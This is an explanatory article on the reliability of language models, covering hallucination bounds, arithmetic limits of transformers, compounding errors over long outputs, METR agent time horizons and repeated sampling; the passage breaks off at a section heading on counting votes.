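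Models also generate errors that they can recognize. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs that a program could check. The models often wrote proofs with faulty steps, then rejected the same steps when shown them in isolation. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. But it means that better error recognition alone would not stop models from writing errors.

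### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues say that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A system would never be wrong if it looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for well-formed sums and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it would say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, making $\delta$ too large for the bound to imply any errors. Training after pretraining can also increase $\delta$. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

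"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the survival of these errors largely to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for abstaining. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

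Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects to score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

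The incentive is clear, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure its effect by training models under both kinds of grading. On an exact task, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" leaves the single-sample success rate unchanged, because neither is correct, but it helps a user a great deal if they would otherwise act on the wrong answer. Abstaining only works this way if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to report their confidence while filling gaps in proofs, and found many so overconfident that a simple confidence threshold was unreliable.

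### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no language model can avoid errors, whatever its design or training data. They treat a model as a computable function (one that a program can calculate) from input strings to output strings. They then apply diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

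We list all the models in some class as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. We then define the correct answer to each input $s_i$ as something other than $h_i$'s output. In this invented example, the rule adds one to each answer on the diagonal, with 9 becoming 0.

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model $h_0$ | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model $h_1$ | 2 | **7** | 9 |
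| Model $h_2$ | 4 | 3 | **9** |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. To make each one fail infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose an answer to $s_i$ that differs from the outputs of models $h_0$ through $h_i$. Model $h_k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and on every later input.

Later papers extend the argument. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies it to models that sample, by defining the correct answers to exclude each model's most probable one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) covers any architecture and training method, and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

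The proofs are valid, but the "correct" answers in them are built to contradict the models. The correct answer to 2,746 + 3,158 does not depend on what any model outputs. A program that adds perfectly is also a computable function, so it could be on the list. The invented answers would then disagree with this program somewhere, either because one of them is a false sum or because the input was not a sum, but the program would still add perfectly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing power.

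Some problems are too hard for any fast program. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet, so no program can write them all out quickly when $n$ is large. Deciding whether some of a given set of integers add up to a target is probably also too hard, because most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this quickly in every case. These limits apply to ordinary software as much as to language models, and either can avoid a wrong answer by declining to give one.

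Failures on infinitely many inputs can still be extremely rare. Suppose users send $s_0$ half the time, $s_1$ a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time. Model $h_{20}$ is wrong on $s_{20}$ and everything after it, but those inputs together make up less than one in a million prompts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that, with enough good training data, some learning algorithm can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, even though the set of failures stays infinite.

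The algorithm in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorizes question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. Nobody could teach a model addition that way, since there are nearly $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest it. Their proof shows, as they intended, that diagonalization cannot be the cause of the errors people see in practice. But a model has to learn the rule to reach a small error rate on arithmetic, and their proof doesn't address that learning.

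Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the worst case from practice in *The Architecture of Errors*. No finite set of fixes can cover every way of failing at every possible task, but they argue that the same failures recur within one kind of work. In one of their examples, a coding benchmark, two error types account for 86% of failures. However, one is Python's AssertionError, which usually means only that a program failed a test, so a few error types may still include many different faults.

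### No missing information in a sum

A model will also fail if the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Majumdar turns this into a limit that no model can exceed. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the target answer. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the answer without seeing the prompt, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the number still needed after seeing it. The difference is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, and the reliability ceiling is

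$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

A model's only information about the answer $Y$ to a particular question comes from the prompt $X$, and processing $X$ cannot add to that information. The model's output therefore carries at most the fraction $R^*$ of the information in $Y$, however large the model is.

Take the sum of two random digits from 0 to 9. Its entropy is 4.03 bits. If the prompt shows both digits, nothing remains uncertain, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$ and $R^* = 1$. If a smudge hides the second digit, the sum could be any of ten equally likely numbers. That leaves 3.32 bits, and the ceiling falls to 0.18. (The ceiling is a share of information and not a success rate. The best possible success rate with the smudge is 10%.)

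Arithmetic has a ceiling of one, because the numbers and the operation determine the result. A theorem can have many correct proofs, and a complete specification can have many correct programs, but Majumdar treats them as equivalent, so the ceiling is also one in these cases. If the specification is ambiguous, the ceiling is lower until someone supplies the missing details. Majumdar argues that no amount of detail would raise the ceiling to one for creative writing.

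So missing information does not explain why a model gets a sum wrong. Even with a ceiling of one, the answer may be too hard to compute. An encrypted message and its public key together determine the original text, but good encryption makes that text impractical to recover. Kalai and colleagues use decryption as an example of a task where computational hardness causes errors. Multiplication is far easier, but a language model may still have too little computation available when it has to write a digit.

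### A fixed number of layers for each token

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process, but it doesn't add layers. This fixed depth limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces the next token.

Finding the first digit of a product can require the whole calculation. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) show this in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* with two consecutive whole numbers: the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with a 9, and the square of the next number begins with a 1. A model that answers directly has to write that first digit before any of the others.

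Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. The network runs through all its layers again for each new token, and it can use the results it has already written. It can therefore spread a calculation that needs hundreds of sequential steps over hundreds of tokens.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote out only part of its working. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, and for 983 × 43 it could find the partial products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000. But the format it had learned then required it to add as many as nine partial products in one step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. A running total (36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on) would have broken that step into additions of two numbers.

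Large models also have a limit, though a higher one. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without writing any working, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication. Filler tokens, which contain no working, improved Claude Opus 4.5's results. This suggests that some of the benefit of a longer output comes from the extra computation rather than the content of the text.

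*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. Accuracy often approached zero once this figure passed 100, roughly the difficulty of multiplying two five-digit numbers with no zeros.

Writing out the steps also helps with counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, spelled out the word letter by letter and got 1. The prompt contained the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so spelling it out also gave the model each letter separately.

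### Patterns that work on familiar inputs

A network can have enough layers to do a calculation without having learned to do it. Pretraining optimizes prediction, and a shortcut that is right on most of the training text improves prediction almost as much as the correct algorithm would.

Gambardella and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut in Llama 2 and Mistral, small models from 2023. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. With the school method, the last digit is the easy one because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 592 × 392 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. But the first digit can be found by rounding the problem to 600 × 400 = 240,000, and the researchers think the models probably do something similar. When they supplied all the earlier digits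 of the answer correctly, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.43, although the last digit doesn't depend on the others.

Errors in addition also have patterns that a column-by-column procedure would not produce. Bie and colleagues found that models were sometimes better at adding longer numbers than shorter ones. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, they were most often off by three digits, while Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 were usually off by one. These offsets probably reflect how each model splits numbers into tokens. Bie and colleagues also cite earlier work on Llama models, which found that a sum activates several separate, flawed mechanisms that together favor the right answer.

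The same thing happens outside arithmetic. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models kept following a familiar pattern after the context had changed. A model that relies on such patterns will do worst on rare versions of common tasks.

These habits depend on training as well as on the network's design. *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on research in which standard models scored under 1% on multi-digit multiplication, while a specially trained model learned to do it. Mohsenvand's network learned all its worksheet views through an add-on with 1.2% as many parameters as the model. Before that training, eight worked examples in the prompt raised its score only to 158 out of 2,380.

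By 2026 the best models could do multiplications that earlier models had apparently failed. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of multiplying numbers of up to nine digits, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35. According to the same test, no model had solved the hardest problem as of May 2025. The comparison is shaky because the 2025 answer key had a rounding error on that problem, so a correct answer might have been marked wrong, and the older models were not retested.

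Mohsenvand's comparison is stronger evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every multiplication right, including products of two 20-digit numbers, which take 400 single-digit multiplications by the school method. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem and seem to have had no tools. Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems right, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens on long problems. Writing out the working does not help every model. The untrained version of Mohsenvand's network got 23 problems right when it answered directly and 3 when it wrote out its working first.

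A perfect score on all those products doesn't show that a model has learned multiplication for every length. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests could show this for every network that can use earlier steps in later ones, as in written working. The proof starts with a network that looks up each step correctly, then adds a component that raises the score of a wrong token as the text gets longer. The component can be weak enough for the network to pass every test up to any chosen length and fail on a longer problem. Nobody has shown that real models contain such a component, but the three leading models failed only on very long sums.

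## Whether errors must accumulate as the work gets longer

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are bound to fail on long answers because they write one token at a time. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Training can reduce $e$, but for any fixed $e$ above zero, the chance of a correct answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that a real solution would need models that do not generate text token by token. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

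The formula has four premises: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, the model cannot recover from an error, and every token matters. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet the premises. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

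Independence matters less than it seems to. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ spoils the answer, given that nothing before it has. The probability that the whole answer is correct is then exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

whether or not errors are independent. If every $e_t$ is above some fixed positive number, this product falls at least exponentially. But suppose $e_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, so that the first token spoils the answer with probability 25%, the second with 11% and the third with 6%. The product then never falls below 50%, however long the answer. So the argument depends mainly on whether the risk per token stays up as the text grows.

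Whether errors accumulate also depends on what counts as an error. A model that writes a wrong sum in its working and then corrects it can still reach the right answer. The $e$ in LeCun's formula covers only mistakes that the model never corrects, so it can be far lower than the rate at which the model writes something false.

### How many steps a given accuracy allows

The same formula applies to larger steps than tokens, such as moves in a puzzle. Let $p$ now be the accuracy of a single step rather than of a whole answer. A task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $s = p^H$, and taking logarithms gives

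$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

This is the longest task that a model can complete with success rate $s$ if its accuracy is constant and it never repairs an error.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows about ten times as many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to counter LeCun's pessimism. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy multiplies the length of the tasks that a model can finish, even though the gain looks negligible on a benchmark of short tasks.

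The required success rate has just as large an effect on how many steps a model can complete. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% divides that number by 69, whatever the accuracy per step. A model that completes 693-step tasks half the time reaches 99% success only on tasks of ten steps or fewer.

By the formula, a working of 10,000 tokens will end in the right answer 90% of the time only if no more than about one token in 95,000 makes the answer wrong. Today's models that reach this accuracy must either make very few serious mistakes or repair many of the ones they make.

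### Counting decisions instead of tokens

Many tokens in a proof or a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that correctness hinges on a small number of "key tokens", which depend on distant context or on knowledge. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, their model is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

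where $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate of the other tokens, is much smaller than $e_{\text{key}}$ and falls as the context grows. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens with 50 key tokens, each wrong 1% of the time, and suppose the others are never wrong. The answer is correct 61% of the time. LeCun's formula with the same 1% for every token gives 0.004%.

The effect of length on reliability then depends on how $k$ grows with $n$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, reliability falls as a power of $n$, which is much slower than exponential decay. If $k$ grows with the square root of $n$, reliability falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If a task needs only a fixed number of key decisions, reliability stops falling once the model has made them.

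The evidence that $k$ grows slowly is weak, though. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stayed constant, $k$ would be proportional to $n$, and accuracy would still decay exponentially, though at a lower rate. The second factor can also shrink to zero even if $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero. This happens, although slowly, if the error rate at position $t$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to measured accuracy on any benchmark.

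On many exact tasks, $k$ clearly grows with the size of the problem. Adding two 300-digit numbers correctly requires getting all 300 columns right. In their later paper, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability stays hard to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. They add that in the studies people usually cite for steep decay, accuracy falls as the problem's structure becomes more complex, such as when there are more facts to combine, and not because of the number of tokens itself. A model that uses more words for the same calculation is therefore not necessarily less reliable.

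### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total.

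Nearly all the models they tried got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free record within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% it would have lasted 69. The accuracy of individual turns fell as the conversation went on. (Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so one early slip did not make all the later turns count as wrong.)

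The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell for the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the same manner, so a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

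So assuming a constant error rate can be too optimistic, in which case LeCun's formula understates the problem. But versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. One reason may be that their reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. Another may be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons anew each time. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read did not refer to earlier answers.

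Reasoning also let models do far more in one response. When the user sent many words at once and wanted only the final total, DeepSeek-V3 could handle at most six words without writing out its working. DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 at a success rate of 80%, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. This test may overstate its reliability, however, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of in a chain of 2,176 dependent steps.

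Errors can also cluster in particular attempts. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used the probabilities of the tokens in a model's working to predict whether its answer would be wrong. For some combinations of model and benchmark, they predicted best using only an early part of the working. They infer that the model had already settled on a wrong approach by then. For others, they needed the whole text because uncertainty kept building up. Their predictions about these two patterns held for 20 of 23 combinations.

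Clustering of this kind makes long correct answers more common than they would be if the same average error rate applied to every attempt. Suppose half of all attempts have a 2% error rate per token and the other half have none, for an average of 1%. An answer of 200 tokens is then correct 51% of the time. If every attempt had a 1% error rate, it would be correct $(1-0.01)^{200}$, or 13%, of the time.

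Exponential decay still often describes the data well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three types of curve for 36 combinations of model and task, and exponential decay fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some critical length and then dropped. The rate of decay depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. Since the error rate varies this much between tasks and models, token-by-token generation alone does not determine it.

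### What recovery changes

Suppose that a model on the right track makes an error at each step with probability $e$, and that a model on the wrong track gets back with probability $r$. If $c_t$ is the probability of being on the right track after $t$ steps, then

$$c_{t+1} = (1-e)\,c_t + r\,(1-c_t)$$

As the number of steps grows, $c_t$ approaches $r/(e+r)$. With an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of recovery at each step, that limit is 91%. Without recovery, $r$ is zero and the model reduces to LeCun's $(1-e)^n$. Miranda proposes fitting the model to systems that write proofs and use a checker such as Lean to detect invalid steps. If it fits them better than LeCun's formula does, his algebra would still be correct, but his assumption that errors are never recovered from would not hold for these systems.

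A system can recover from a wrong step only if it has some sign of the error, and it may have discarded the text that contained that sign. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) study this in *LEAD* using two puzzles, with the winning strategy given to the models in the prompt. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places along a line in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

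One way to avoid self-conditioning is to make each move in a separate call that gives the model only the current position. This generally worked better than writing the whole solution in one answer. But the model then has no earlier text to compare a move with, and nothing later can correct a wrong move.

In Tower of Hanoi this did little harm, because OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time with up to 12 disks. Voting on every move deals with errors that rare, which is how another team's system completed a million-move version of the puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time, but on a few positions o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once $n$ reached 12. Sampling such a move repeatedly and taking a vote usually confirms the mistake. The hard positions differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

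Variation in the error rate between steps has the opposite effect to variation between attempts, making the formula overestimate success. If a model never fails on 99 steps of a 100-step task and fails 60% of the time on the remaining one, its average error rate per step is 0.6%. From that average, the formula gives a 55% chance of success, but the true chance is 40%.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and the system takes a vote among the results. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may notice and fix before the system commits to the move. With this method o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping up to $n = 13$, or 195 moves, but it failed beyond $n = 11$ when it made each move in isolation.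 Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves and raised it on hard ones. GPT-5.2 also became more accurate on later moves when its first move was right, so correct earlier moves can help as much as wrong ones hurt.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Both puzzles became well known through *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Success collapsed beyond a certain size, which was about eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people who cannot all be left together, models seldom made more than five valid moves. Past the point of collapse, the models also wrote less working, and giving them the solution strategy hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in general reasoning.

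Critics replied that the test measured the wrong thing. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and a model that has to list them all may reach its output limit. The same models could write a short program that printed a full solution. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because a boat that holds three people cannot get more than five pairs across.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested these objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits could not be the cause of failure. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. The critics were right about River Crossing, however. Once the puzzles all had solutions, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. Length was a poor guide to difficulty in this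 puzzle, because the model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those solutions are much shorter, but there are far fewer ways to reach them.

Sinha and colleagues instead attribute the Tower of Hanoi failures to errors in execution, because the models followed the right procedure for many moves before going wrong. The horizon formula shows how such errors can look like a sudden collapse. If a model makes each move with 99.73% accuracy and never recovers from a mistake, it succeeds 71% of the time with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. The success rate falls because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, while the accuracy per move stays the same.

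This is a good answer to the claim that the models could not reason. But 50% success is useless to anyone who needs a long procedure carried out correctly, whether the cause is poor reasoning or poor execution. The cause does affect the remedy, because a model that knows the procedure can write a program and let the computer make the moves.

### Agents and the length of human work

Nobody can say how many steps an agent's software repair contains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of estimates by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, though the agent may work much faster. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance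 of success.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple interpretation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

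The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant half-life predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes would have given 44 minutes at 80%.

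In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the risk of failure per minute (the hazard) can rise or fall over time. The best fit for every AI model had a falling hazard. If the hazard does fall, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

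But a falling curve does not show that the risk falls during a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a half-life of 30 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 75% of 30-minute tasks, 62.5% of one-hour tasks and 56% of 90-minute tasks. If we treated these figures as the course of a single task, the risk would appear to be 25% in the first half hour, 17% in the second and 10% in the third, even though it is constant for both kinds of task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of METR's type can never rule out a rising risk within tasks. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for GPT-5, a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, can also produce the curve.

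Zhao shows that repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. The horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, so runs of the same task agree more than constant hazards would allow. Zhao's own estimates for five frontier models in METR's first data set count against a constant or falling hazard. With the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human task times.

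Zhao suggests that the hazard may rise as a task goes on, or that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty for an AI. The second explanation is at least partly right. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk per minute were constant and the same for all tasks, almost all of them would have had mixed results. Fithian (2026) also finds, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily.

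Time horizons have grown quickly despite these doubts about what they measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some abilities as still improving exponentially. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how human times were treated and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change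 the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Nobody has a good measurement of the 99% horizon. METR says it would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extrapolation is no substitute. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate $s$ as

$$h\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The curve that passes through GPT-5's two published horizons puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, whereas a constant half-life would put it at two minutes. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long as those from METR's type of curve, though both fit the data about equally well. A horizon of 12 hours at even odds thus tells a user very little about which tasks the agent will get right 99 times in 100.

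### Where small errors do multiply

Mohsenvand's arithmetic network shows that autoregressive generation does not always become less accurate as the output gets longer. Greedy decoding never gets a worksheet step wrong, so adding digits does not lower its success rate. At temperature 1, LeCun's formula applies because the surrounding program cannot correct a wrong digit. At the 4.6% error rate for 5 + 6, a sum with 100 such columns would be correct less than 1% of the time. Both versions write one token at a time and differ only in their error rate per step.

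The argument still holds when a system cannot repair its errors and the risk at each step does not shrink. Under those conditions, long work fails, and an error rate that looks negligible on a short test can ruin a longer task.

Checking every step does not by itself remove the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a system that checks each step, retries it if the check fails and builds on the first version that passes. Let $\alpha$ be the largest share of accepted steps that are wrong. To guarantee that all $N$ steps are correct with probability $1-\delta$ when errors are permanent, the system needs

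$$\alpha < 1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

For 95% reliability over 100 steps, at most about one in 2,000 accepted steps can be wrong. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is about one in 20,000. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but only better generation or a better check can lower $\alpha$. A weaker check may be enough if the system can find and repair earlier mistakes.

The formula also applies to work that doesn't involve long texts. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them in parallel. But if all 1,000 answers need to be right, a solver with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right will fail 63% of the time, whether the solver is a human or a language model.

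## Repeated sampling and majority voting

A model that solves a problem one time in four has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. But the user then has ten answers, perhaps all different, and needs a way to tell which is right. Taking more samples always raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it doesn't always make the correct answer easier to pick out, and can make it harder if the user goes by majority vote.

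### Coverage, and the questions a model almost never solves

Coverage is the probability that at least one of $N$ samples is correct. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Even a small $p$ is enough if the user can afford many samples. At $p = 1\%$, 300 samples give a coverage of 95%.

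The formula applies to a single question, so putting a benchmark average into it can give a badly wrong result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used published answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The model's average success rate was 27%. If every problem had that success rate, coverage at ten tries would be 96%. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

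Suppose a model solves half of all problems 54% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average is also 27%, but its coverage at ten tries is only 50%, because the extra tries go to problems it has already solved or cannot solve. Any spread in difficulty lowers coverage at a given average. Coverage rises steeply with $p$ at first and then flattens out, so the easy problems gain less coverage than the hard ones lose.

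A problem that a model solves in 0.1% of samples has a 1% chance of being solved in ten samples and is nearly certain to be solved in 10,000. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of the problems at least once.

Coverage grows more slowly when more of the problems are very hard. Suppose that, for small $p$, the density of problems with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$. The chance that all $N$ samples fail on a single problem is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially with $N$. Averaged over the problems, this gives an unsolved share that shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

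Models tend to fail on the same problems, so adding samples from a second model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two raised the system's success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the five points that independent failures would have given. The benchmark SWE-Bench Verified has 500 software repairs, including 26 that none of the 175 systems submitted by developers had completed.

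### Counting votes

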